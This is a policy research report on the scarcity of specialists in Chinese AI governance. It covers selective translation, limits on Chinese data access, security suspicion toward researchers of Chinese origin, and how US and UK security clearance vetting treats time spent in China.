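The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has set up a group on Chinese AI governance. Its *China AI Governance* outlines plans to compare Chinese and Western policies, advise decision-makers and convene official and unofficial talks with Chinese participants. It describes research on China's AI industry and governance as scarce, and work that turns such research into practical solutions as scarcer still. The initiative has a reason to stress the shortage, since it has just started a group on the subject. These biographies cannot show how many more specialists the organisations would hire if they could find them.

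Several people are also involved in more than one of these projects. Hine is an affiliate of Concordia, Murphy has written for DigiChina, and Paul Triolo contributed to both DigiChina's forum and the Shanghai report. There are therefore fewer specialists than the number of projects suggests, and when two projects reach the same conclusion, it may rest on the same person's judgement.

### Fragmented work and selective translation

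No single organisation decides which Chinese documents English readers need. Analysts cited in the South China Morning Post (Seth, 2026) blame funding cuts and fewer exchanges for a disjointed network of government programmes, think tanks and independent researchers. They worry that this makes Beijing harder for Washington to understand. Seth gives the example of the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026. Both governments described a relationship of "strategic stability", but only the White House added that it would rest on fairness and reciprocity.

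Under this arrangement, several teams may translate a famous plan while nobody translates a less exciting one. DigiChina tries to avoid this by coordinating translations with other groups, but gaps remain. In 2023 Sheehan compiled a table of nine notable Chinese documents on AI governance, with links to English translations where he had them. Seven had a full translation. The other two came from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which outranks every ministry. One had a partial translation, and the other, on ethics in science and technology, had none.

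The projects choose documents in different ways. ChinAI's choices depend partly on what interests its readers. Two readers voted in the comments on Ding's July list, and both preferred an essay on the political power of American AI companies and a discussion of companion robots to CAICT's safety tests of AI agents, which Ding had described as worth following closely. Other readers may have voted differently by email. The Interpret: China team at CSIS considers who published a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy.

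Tanner Greer, who commissions translations of Chinese political writing, described another method in City Journal. He reads dozens of essays on a subject and picks five to eight that seem representative. He starts with intellectuals who have party affiliations but no formal power, because they can speak more plainly than officials. However, he recognises that their views are not policy. The most authoritative documents are usually the most guarded, so a translator often has to choose between a clear statement and an authoritative one.

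Even an archive of accurate translations can give a distorted picture. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, published in 2026, examined 335 texts from Interpret: China alongside their translations. It concluded that the selection and presentation of documents shaped the archive's picture of China more than systematic differences between the Chinese and the English did. The archive mostly portrayed China in terms of security competition and economic development, which are natural subjects for an archive aimed at policymakers. Because the study covered only texts in the archive, it cannot show how far they differ from Chinese writing in general. Still, a reader searching the archive for signs of rivalry would find many, and could wrongly conclude that Chinese writers discuss little else.

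### Restricted access to Chinese data

Translators also depend on what the Chinese government lets foreigners read. In 2018 Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed 562 social scientists outside mainland China who study the country. About 9 per cent said that in the previous ten years the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning. Of those who use archives, 26 per cent reported trouble getting access.

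Conditions have probably worsened since then. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex wrote that foreign scholars were finding it harder to get basic Chinese statistics and academic journals. He cited a March 2023 report that China would limit access to its largest academic database, CNKI, and warned that new national-security rules could expose researchers to substantial penalties just for collecting or transmitting data. A Wall Street Journal article on tighter limits on overseas access to databases mentioned CSET among other think tanks.

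AI governance researchers may lose less than historians or economists from limits on access to Chinese sources. The Chinese government has to publish its AI rules because it wants companies to follow them, and in July 2026 Ding could still link to ten Chinese articles from roughly the previous week. But the academic debates that precede a rule take place partly in journals. A researcher without CNKI might be able to read a new regulation but not the scholarly arguments that shaped it, and Sheehan's method relies on those arguments.

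Interviews have also become harder to get. Truex reported that some people in China decline to talk to anyone with a Western affiliation, and that those who agree are more guarded than they were a decade ago. He expected that a dissertation that once would have drawn on a hundred interviews with officials might now have to rely on a couple of dozen. If this continues, studies like Carnegie's will become harder to do. Chang (2026), in *China Studies in 2026*, calls research access "a fragile foundation" for the wider field. The funding programme Chang works for now offers grants for developing collective resources, which could help scholars who cannot get the material on their own.

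### Machine translation

With language models, a researcher who knows no Chinese can read almost any public Chinese document within minutes. This could reduce selection bias, because researchers would not have to wait for CSET or ChinAI's readers to choose a text. Language models would not help with documents that foreigners cannot open, and a fluent translation can still be wrong.

ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from early 2024, presented a professional translator's reasons for caution. She thought ChatGPT's translations were no better than Google Translate's. Both tools mistranslated an English sentence that said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children develop speech more slowly. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but both Chinese translations meant that there was evidence, with some limits.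 A person in an online argument had made the same mistake earlier.

These examples are old and involved translation from English into Chinese, so they are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would translate a Politburo readout. A better test would use passages that specialists have already argued over, such as the Third Plenum's clause on AI *anquan*. Fluent readers could then check whether the model's translation was defensible and whether the output included a warning that another was possible.

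Some problems would remain even if a model translated every sentence correctly. CSIS warns users of its archive that translation often requires subjective judgement and that a phrase can have several interpretations. A researcher who gave a model only the English version of CnAISDA's Paris document would not learn that the Chinese version lacks the word "thresholds". Nor would a perfect translation of the new Five-Year Plan show that the previous plan contained the same request to Chinese companies. A current model might well find both points if the researcher supplied the other texts and asked for a comparison, but the researcher would need to know which texts to compare.

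## Researchers of Chinese origin under security suspicion

Several of the people who explain Chinese AI to English readers come from China, including Sihao Huang and Jeffrey Ding. The more than 100,000 Chinese graduate students at American universities in 2025/26 already know the language and could be recruited to this work. Many also know people in Chinese universities, companies or ministries who can tell them how things work there.

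Contacts in China that are useful to researchers also attract suspicion. A former classmate at a Chinese ministry can help a researcher understand a new rule, but a counterintelligence officer may see the classmate as a possible recruiter. 80,000 Hours says Chinese citizenship or heritage can be "a meaningful advantage" in some jobs, but it advises Chinese people considering jobs as China analysts at American think tanks to think carefully about the political situation first.

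### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Jeff Sessions, then the US attorney general, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to prosecute Chinese theft of trade secrets, including in "research labs and universities". In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with at least 150 defendants, according to AAJA Voices. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that only 19 of the 77 included charges related to economic espionage or the theft of intellectual property. According to another analysis, published in the South China Morning Post, prosecutors alleged in just three cases that secrets had reached Chinese agents.

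About two dozen of the defendants were academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Prosecutors typically accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations from American funders, and several of the best-known cases failed. A court acquitted Anming Hu in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022 after 371 days, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). But a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese background, of lying to the FBI about his ties to China.

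The Justice Department responded to the criticism by saying that it brings cases over conduct, not ethnicity. It also said there was no definition of a China Initiative case, and it removed several failed prosecutions from its website, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable success rate. Andrew Lelling, a former federal prosecutor in Boston, gave a reasonable explanation of why there were few espionage charges, saying that espionage takes longer to investigate than undisclosed affiliations.

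*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the main American law against stealing trade secrets, and inferred defendants' origin from their names. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The increase does not prove that prosecutors were biased, because theft for Chinese companies may have become more common, and those companies may find it easier to recruit people who speak Chinese.

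Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American association. According to MIT Technology Review, he found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged but significantly less likely to be convicted. If prosecutors had required equally good evidence against everyone, conviction rates should have been roughly equal. The lower rate suggests that they charged some defendants of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence, although cases that depend on witnesses or records in China may also be harder to prove.

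The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022 and announced a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had separately spent six years investigating its grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. The NIH director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

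### What has happened since 2025

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that included instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended the instructions as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers dropped the instructions in January 2026, after 82 groups had supported a letter opposing them.

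Prosecutions of Chinese researchers continued anyway, but shifted from senior professors to young researchers on temporary visas, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, which summarised reports from May 2026 in *Science* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Prosecutors charged Jian Yunqing, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, over a wheat fungus that they called a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism. Plant scientists told *Science* that the strain was already widespread in the United States. Other cases involved mislabelled packages of common laboratory materials. The US government expelled four researchers after their convictions.

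These researchers had broken import rules, and officials said strict enforcement protects American farming. Critics objected to the penalties. A former FBI agent said prosecutors used to reserve criminal charges for truly deadly viruses.

NextShark's *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a private law firm, said in June 2026 that the United States was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He was speaking at a panel held by the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) covers the same complaint, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Fisher added that most investigations had not yet led to charges. Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which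 he called less visible but more effective. If they are right, a count of criminal cases like the one from 2021 would miss most of what is happening.

### Visas, universities and AI companies

The main visa restriction is Proclamation 10043, which Donald Trump signed in May 2020 and Joe Biden kept. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Trump then contradicted him, and in August spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. The number of Chinese graduate students in 2025/26 suggests that no mass expulsion followed, but it does not measure how many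 applicants the government refused or how many students never applied.

Since September 2020, Britain has vetted students from China and some other countries who want to do postgraduate work in AI or other subjects with possible uses in advanced weapons. A Chinese postgraduate student of machine learning therefore needs approval, while one who studies AI policy in a politics department probably does not.

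American state laws can be less selective. A 2023 Florida law requires public universities to get permission from a state board before hiring graduate assistants from China and six other countries. The law covers students of Chinese politics as well as students of chip design, although the politics students have access to much less that is worth stealing and have more of the knowledge that AI governance lacks.

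In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants because of worries about Chinese espionage. AI companies rarely explain whom they examine more closely or why, so it is hard to tell whether they focus mainly on people in sensitive jobs or on people with Chinese names.

### Effects on scientists

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023), the most widely cited survey, covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States and 45 per cent were avoiding federal grant applications.

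The respondents were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to reach rather than at random, and frightened scientists had more reason to answer. The 2022 preprint of *Caught in the Crossfire* warned that the sample's biases probably exaggerate the harm. Considering a move is also a much smaller step than making one, and SCCEI notes that most Chinese-born scientists in the United States intend to stay.

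The same study tracked actual moves, using the institutions that scientists listed on more than 2.3 million papers. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. These figures do not depend on who chose to answer a survey, but they are weaker evidence of why people left, because annual departures had been growing since 2010, when there were about 900. They passed 2,600 in 2021, by which time the pandemic had disrupted travel and careers. Better-funded Chinese universities may also have attracted some people who had no fear of prosecution.

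*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined the NIH investigations. Scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China went on to publish less in the life sciences, and their papers had less impact overall. The study also included interviews with 12 scientists, only about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years. The harm therefore extended beyond scientists of Chinese heritage to others with Chinese colleagues.

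Some scientists changed what they studied. Inside Higher Ed quotes a survey report in which respondents described moving to topics "deemed less sensitive" and working only in domestic teams. A similar change among AI governance researchers could be harmful and hard to notice. Someone who had planned to study the Chinese military's use of AI might choose European regulation instead, and the loss would not appear in data on departures.

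### What policy researchers report

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who run laboratories or depend on federal science grants, and few AI governance researchers do either. Greitens and Truex surveyed China scholars, whose work is closer to AI governance, but asked about trouble with the Chinese authorities, not Western ones. For researchers like these, the best available evidence on suspicion in the West is a few personal accounts.

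Haiqing Yu, a professor in Australia who studies the social credit system, writes in *Conducting China-related research in the context of COVID-19* (2022) that even a researcher's identity can come into question "for being 'Chinese'". She describes peer reviewers who insist that any discussion of the Chinese internet include censorship and Beijing's interference abroad. She also cites Chi Zhang and Tung-Yi Kho, who argue that reviewers guess an anonymous author's origin from the paper's topic or its English and then too readily confuse Chinese authors with the Chinese authorities.

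Ethics committees were another obstacle. Yu says Australian committees considered WeChat, the app most Chinese people use to communicate, too insecure for research interviews. Their concern was reasonable, because the Chinese authorities can read WeChat messages and might punish someone for an answer. But their objection made it harder to ask Chinese citizens about social credit at a time when Western politicians were repeating a myth about it.

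Yu also mentions that Australia's acting education minister vetoed six humanities grants in December 2021, two of them for research on China. The vetoes are evidence of political interference with research, but not necessarily of suspicion towards Chinese-born researchers. Her account is one person's experience in one country, so it does not show how common such treatment is.

A company can also lose Chinese-born staff partly because of what it says about China. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and moved to Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that had called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most people at the company would disagree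 with the phrase, but he still could not see a way to stay.

Yao attributed the other 60 per cent to reasons he could not disclose because they involved internal information. His case therefore does not show that the statements alone drove him out, and he did not say that anyone had investigated or mistreated him. He was a technical researcher, but the announcement that offended him was about policy. A Chinese-born member of a company's policy team would probably find such language at least as hard to ignore, since the job might include defending it.

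### Suspicion from the Chinese side

A researcher with ties to both countries can face distrust in China too. Yu remembers people there as fairly open 20 years ago. Ten years later they had begun to guard themselves against international researchers, including Chinese academics employed by Western universities, and by 2022 she was describing a culture of "stranger suspicion and exclusion". According to 80,000 Hours, more than six months of foreign study may also disqualify Chinese citizens from some public-sector jobs, such as police posts.

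In March 2021 Beijing banned several European politicians, scholars and institutions from travelling to China or doing business there. Among them was MERICS, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on China. Beijing was responding to European sanctions on Chinese officials, not to a particular piece of research. The sanctions still punished an institute that was useful to China's reputation, and that published Vincent Brussee's correction of the social credit myth the following year.

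Scholars in both the United States and China recognise the problem. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Peking University held two conferences for academics from both countries, including specialists in AI governance. *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy 2024) calls the "securitization of everything" the main obstacle to lasting ties between American and Chinese scholars. The participants all had an interest in more exchange, but they reported as many disagreements within each national group as between the two.

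### The security case

Chinese companies benefit from stolen AI technology, and the clearest recent example is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer (not the translator Jeffrey Ding). According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

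While still working at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which his company promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technology experts. Prosecutors said he got an intern to use his badge so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

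In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that these charges required proof that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of this. The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's summary of the ruling in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

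The trade-secret convictions stood. Prosecutors sought nearly six years in prison (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence asked for home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day, still above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

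The ruling matters for claims about Chinese spying because the court found that espionage was not proven in the best-known AI case. It matters less to a company that wants to protect its designs, since a Chinese competitor could use the files equally well whether the thief wanted to serve his government or get rich.

Chinese law is a further reason for concern, because Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. An engineer who has no wish to spy could receive a demand that is hard to refuse. However, the duty falls on Chinese citizens, and China does not recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who has become an American citizen is no longer a Chinese citizen under Chinese law.

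The Chinese authorities can pressure people through their relatives, whatever passport those people hold. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to press his son, a former city official, to return. Beijing accused the son of corruption. A Brooklyn jury convicted three people over the scheme in 2023. The case shows that the authorities use families in this way, but not how often they do so to researchers.

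### Screening by access or by origin

Linwei Ding's case is a reason for companies to respond to these risks by controlling what everyone in a sensitive job can see and copy, rather than by treating Chinese-born applicants as a threat. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010, joined Google in 2019 and began taking files three years later, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him. A background check in 2019 could not have found a plan he had probably not yet made. An alert on large transfers to personal accounts might have caught him within weeks, and so might a check on why his badge was being used while he was abroad.

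Origin has some bearing on the risk. Someone who speaks Chinese and knows Chinese investors can sell stolen designs in China more easily than most colleagues could, and Chinese intelligence officers may find them easier to approach. But origin is a very crude test. Suppose an AI company employs 500 people born in China and one of them intends to steal. Refusing to hire anyone born in China would have excluded the thief along with 499 honest employees, and it would not stop a thief born in the United States.

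Assessing the legal and family pressures also requires asking about each person. The relevant facts are whether someone is a Chinese citizen, has close relatives in China or has taken money from a Chinese institution, and two people with the same ancestry may differ on these. Investigators for American security clearances already ask about each applicant's foreign relatives and contacts.

Access controls slow down engineers who need to share work, and they cannot stop an employee from remembering a design and describing it later. A company facing a determined foreign intelligence service might reasonably use both access controls and individual checks for its few most sensitive jobs.

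Controls based on access would barely affect most AI governance researchers, because they work mainly with published laws, speeches and papers. Screening by origin would harm their work by excluding many of the people best able to read those documents, and it would protect almost nothing secret. Some policy staff at AI companies are an exception because they see unreleased models or security plans. They could follow the same rules as engineers with similar access.

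Clear rules would also help people who want to comply. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, argued that the Justice Department should separate research-integrity cases from espionage cases, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). The director of the Asian American Scholar Forum said that written, specific policies reduce racial bias. A think tank could apply both ideas by telling all staff which foreign payments and affiliations they must declare and treating a late form as an administrative matter unless there is evidence of something worse.

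## Security clearances and the route into government

US officials share classified intelligence on China only with people who hold a security clearance, which is the government's decision that someone may see classified material. Researchers who want to advise officials from within government will often need one. The published rules don't automatically disqualify applicants who have lived in China, though they do require applicants with Chinese friends to explain a lot more. Many American students nevertheless think that living there would ruin their chances of getting a clearance.

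### The American process

Applicants for a security clearance need a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a particular job (USFCR, *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, 2026), so researchers can't get a clearance in advance to become more employable. With rare exceptions, applicants must also be US citizens. This excludes Chinese nationals in graduate programs at American universities, however well they know China.

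The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers homes, jobs, foreign travel, close or continuing contact with foreigners, debts, arrests and drug use, mostly over the past seven or ten years. Agencies have started using a simpler form, but they collected only a little over 300 of them between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council doesn't expect everyone to use the new form until September 2027.

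Next, investigators check records and interview the applicant and people who know them. Most of these investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also makes 85 per cent of the government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025). Some agencies, including the CIA, also require a polygraph.

Finally, an adjudicator decides whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. Every agency uses the same 13 criteria, from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. Adjudicators have to consider the whole person, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur. They may not discriminate by national origin, but they must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security, so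 a plausible innocent explanation may not be enough.

An applicant who works for a contractor can challenge a refusal before an administrative judge, but the process can take years. In *ISCR Case No. 20-03202* (Murphy, 2022), the applicant applied in November 2018, and the Defense Department sent her its list of concerns in January 2020. She represented herself, and in March 2022 the judge refused the clearance because she had not resolved the concerns about her connections to China.

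### Foreign influence, foreign preference and drugs

The guideline on foreign influence matters most to people who study China. It covers foreign contacts and financial interests that could divide a person's loyalties or give someone abroad a way to pressure them. Adjudicators consider which country is involved and whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets, so applicants with contacts in China start at a disadvantage. A foreign contact counts against the applicant if it creates a "heightened risk" of manipulation or coercion, and so does living with someone who creates such a risk. The guideline lists compromising conduct while abroad as a disqualifying condition, but not living abroad itself.

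An applicant can answer these concerns by showing that the contact is too casual and infrequent to matter, or that the friend's position makes it unlikely the applicant will have to choose between the friend's interests and those of the United States. The applicant can also show ties to the United States so deep and longstanding that an adjudicator can expect the applicant to put American interests first.

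The guideline on foreign preference concerns people who act as if they favour another country. Holding a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify someone, but applying for one, hiding a foreign passport or taking a job with a foreign government may. Most Americans who have studied in Beijing have done none of these things.

Working in China is more likely to complicate a clearance than studying there. 80,000 Hours expects people who worked for foreign media in China to get clearances more easily than those who worked for organisations affiliated with the Chinese government. It also warns that a job at Huawei, SenseTime or Zhipu, all of which face American trade restrictions, could make a clearance harder to get later. These are career advisers' judgements rather than official rules, but they are consistent with the guidelines.

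Adjudicators follow federal law on drugs, so cannabis use counts against people even in states that allow it. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some medical cannabis products to a less restricted legal category. Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains that this did not help people with clearances, because the drug guideline applies to all five categories of controlled substances. Cannabis use while holding a clearance remains disqualifying.

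A 2026 decision from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals describes past recreational use as relevant but "not determinative". Applicants can point out that they used the drug rarely or long ago, show that they have stopped, and sign a statement that any future use would be grounds for losing the clearance. But in March 2026 another judge at the same office denied a clearance to an applicant who had not resolved the concerns about drug use (Borgstrom 2026).

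### A hypothetical applicant

Suppose Rachel, a 28-year-old American, did a two-year master's degree in Beijing. She still messages two Chinese friends most weeks, a schoolteacher and an official at the industry ministry. She sometimes used cannabis at university in the United States, most recently four years ago. A research contractor wants to hire her to study Chinese AI and sponsors her for a Top Secret clearance.

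Rachel's two years in Beijing are the easiest fact to defend, since residence alone does not disqualify an applicant. They may still slow the investigation, because American investigators can't easily interview people in Beijing. It would help if she could name classmates or teachers who knew her there and now live in the United States. She should also be ready to explain who paid for the degree, because a Chinese government scholarship would be a connection to a foreign government.

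Her friends are harder to explain. She messages them every week, so she can't argue that the contact is casual and infrequent, and would have to rely on who the friends are and on her ties at home. The schoolteacher has no obvious interest in American secrets, but the official works for the Chinese state in the field Rachel would be studying. An adjudicator could reasonably worry that the ministry or an intelligence service would use the friendship. Rachel could let that contact lapse and say so, but she would lose a source who might explain how the ministry works, which is partly why the contractor wants her.

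The cannabis use is probably manageable if she has stopped and is willing to sign the statement. It would look worse if she had also smoked in Beijing. The guidelines treat breaking another country's laws while there as a possible source of blackmail, and the Chinese police might have a record of it.

Rachel could hurt her chances most by deliberately omitting a relevant fact from the questionnaire. The omission is a separate ground for refusal, even if an adjudicator would have forgiven the fact itself. If she forgot to list the official and corrected the form before anyone confronted her, that would count in her favour.

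She might well get the clearance on these facts, but it isn't guaranteed. An adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or an exception with conditions that reduce the risk.

### How long it takes

The official averages vary with whose cases they include. The first two rows below come from the Performance Accountability Council. The third comes from ClearanceJobs, a news site about clearances, which reported figures DCSA gave to an industry committee in 2026.

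| Measure, from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Contractors' employees, all cases, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The government-wide average includes large numbers of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes, and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The third row is more relevant to Rachel, though she could easily wait longer than its 243 days. Adjudication after the investigation takes 126 of those days, more than half the total.

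These figures may be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers. GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start checking how reliable the data are.

About 80 per cent of people can start work after a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Only around half of agencies supplied data, however. For the most sensitive positions, the preliminary decision took 24 days on average in the latest quarter. But it depends on a form that raises no concerns and a few quick checks, so an applicant with close friends in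 China is less likely to be able to start early.

### How Britain differs

Britain also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, and a central body, UK Security Vetting, does most of the checks. Regular access to secret material normally requires a Security Check. Top-secret work requires Developed Vetting, which adds a long interview about the applicant's private life and finances. Past drug use does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but hiding it is likely to lead to refusal.

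For a China specialist, the main difference in Britain is the residence requirement. Applicants normally need to have lived there for five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so two years in Beijing can cause difficulty even for someone with no Chinese friends, although departments can make exceptions. Britain is more flexible about citizenship and sometimes grants Security Check clearance to foreign nationals.

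### Does time in China hurt an application?

According to the 80,000 Hours careers guide, Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that spending significant time in China, or keeping in close contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. She was speaking on the organisation's podcast in July 2019 (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*).

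Toner was more hopeful in the interview than the guide's summary suggests. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, raised the possibility that too much time in China might count against an applicant. Toner agreed that there was a problem, and said that travel to countries like China causes "a massive headache with clearances" for people who already work on China. But she believed that close and ongoing contact with Chinese nationals was one of the biggest concerns. She hoped, and believed from other people's experience, that someone could live in China, let those contacts lapse and still get a clearance. The guide presents time in China and contact with Chinese people as equal obstacles.

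Toner also said in the interview that she had never worked in the US government. Her time in Beijing and her work at CSET informed her view, but she had no inside knowledge of how adjudicators decide. She guessed that the government was being too cautious, but said this was very hard to judge without the classified information on foreign recruitment.

More recently, The PIE News, which covers international education, quoted Rosie Levine in an article on USCET's March 2026 report. She said there was no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances of approval, but that many students were avoiding programmes there out of caution. Her organisation promotes study in China, so she has a reason to want students to worry less.

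USCET's report is more cautious than her remark suggests. It calls the danger to clearances a widespread perception but never says that the perception is false. It also says that "longer wait times" for applicants who have studied in China deter good candidates. An employer with an urgent vacancy may choose someone else rather than wait, so an applicant can lose the job without being refused a clearance.

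Others are more pessimistic about ties to China. Waldman and Tatar (2019), in *Mistrust and the Hunt for Spies Among Chinese Americans*, found that such ties lead to clearance denials more often than ties to any other country. According to an undated ClearanceJobs article, security officials see any ties to China as a serious risk, including relatives, financial interests and other personal connections. Neither source contradicts Levine, because a student can spend a year in Beijing without forming lasting ties, though a researcher who stays long enough to learn how a ministry works will probably form some.

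Comparing approval rates for applicants who have lived in China with those for similar applicants who haven't would help settle the matter, but the government's quarterly reports contain no denial rates. Even a good comparison could mislead if the people with the closest Chinese friendships never apply, because the remaining applicants would look safer than China specialists in general.

Close contacts in China can lead to a refused clearance, and time spent there may lengthen the process, but nobody has shown that time there leads to refusals by itself. The evidence therefore supports a narrower warning than the one students repeat to each other. The US-China Education Trust wants the government to tell students which kinds of engagement cause concern. In August 2026 it published advice for American academics, *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), with guidance from the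 State Department and the FBI. The advice is for reference only, and following it gives a student no assurance about a later application.

### Working without a clearance

Researchers without a clearance can read published laws, company reports and unclassified assessments, which is enough for most work on AI governance. But they can't take part in classified tests of AI models or read the full results. In 2024, Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, test one of its models for information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The public learned that the tests had happened, but not what the testers asked or exactly how the model answered. Outside researchers have to trust the people who took part in such tests to judge how dangerous a model is.

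A clearance also has drawbacks. Holders must report many foreign contacts and get approval for private trips abroad, and some must submit their writing for review before they publish it. Toner regretted that many of the people who work on China every day in government have spent little or no time in the country. For a researcher who depends on interviews in Beijing, a clearance may not be worth giving those interviews up.

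Congress is the most accessible route into government for people without a clearance. Most staff in congressional offices can draft bills, prepare hearings and question AI companies using unclassified material. In 2019, Toner recommended two fellowships for technical people starting out. TechCongress places them in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in policy jobs. Neither is designed for someone whose main qualification is fluent Chinese. Toner thought anyone serious about this kind of work would need a graduate degree, and suggested summer internships in Washington.

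The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places people who know about AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Fellows in Congress or at a think tank can often start without a clearance, and an agency that requires one can sponsor the fellow.

Federally funded research centres, such as those run by RAND, can also sponsor staff for clearances when a project requires it. These private organisations do research for the government, much of it on defence.

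Little public data exists on how many AI governance researchers reach government by these routes. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and critics quoted in the article worried about the influence this gave one donor. The figure counts fellows at a single moment and doesn't measure how many obtained clearances, knew anything about China or later took permanent government jobs.

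## What outside researchers need to know about intelligence

Many proposals for international AI agreements assume that one state could detect another's secret AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites and four would use human sources, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that this literature does not address how small a site must be to escape detection. The proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects also depends on detection.

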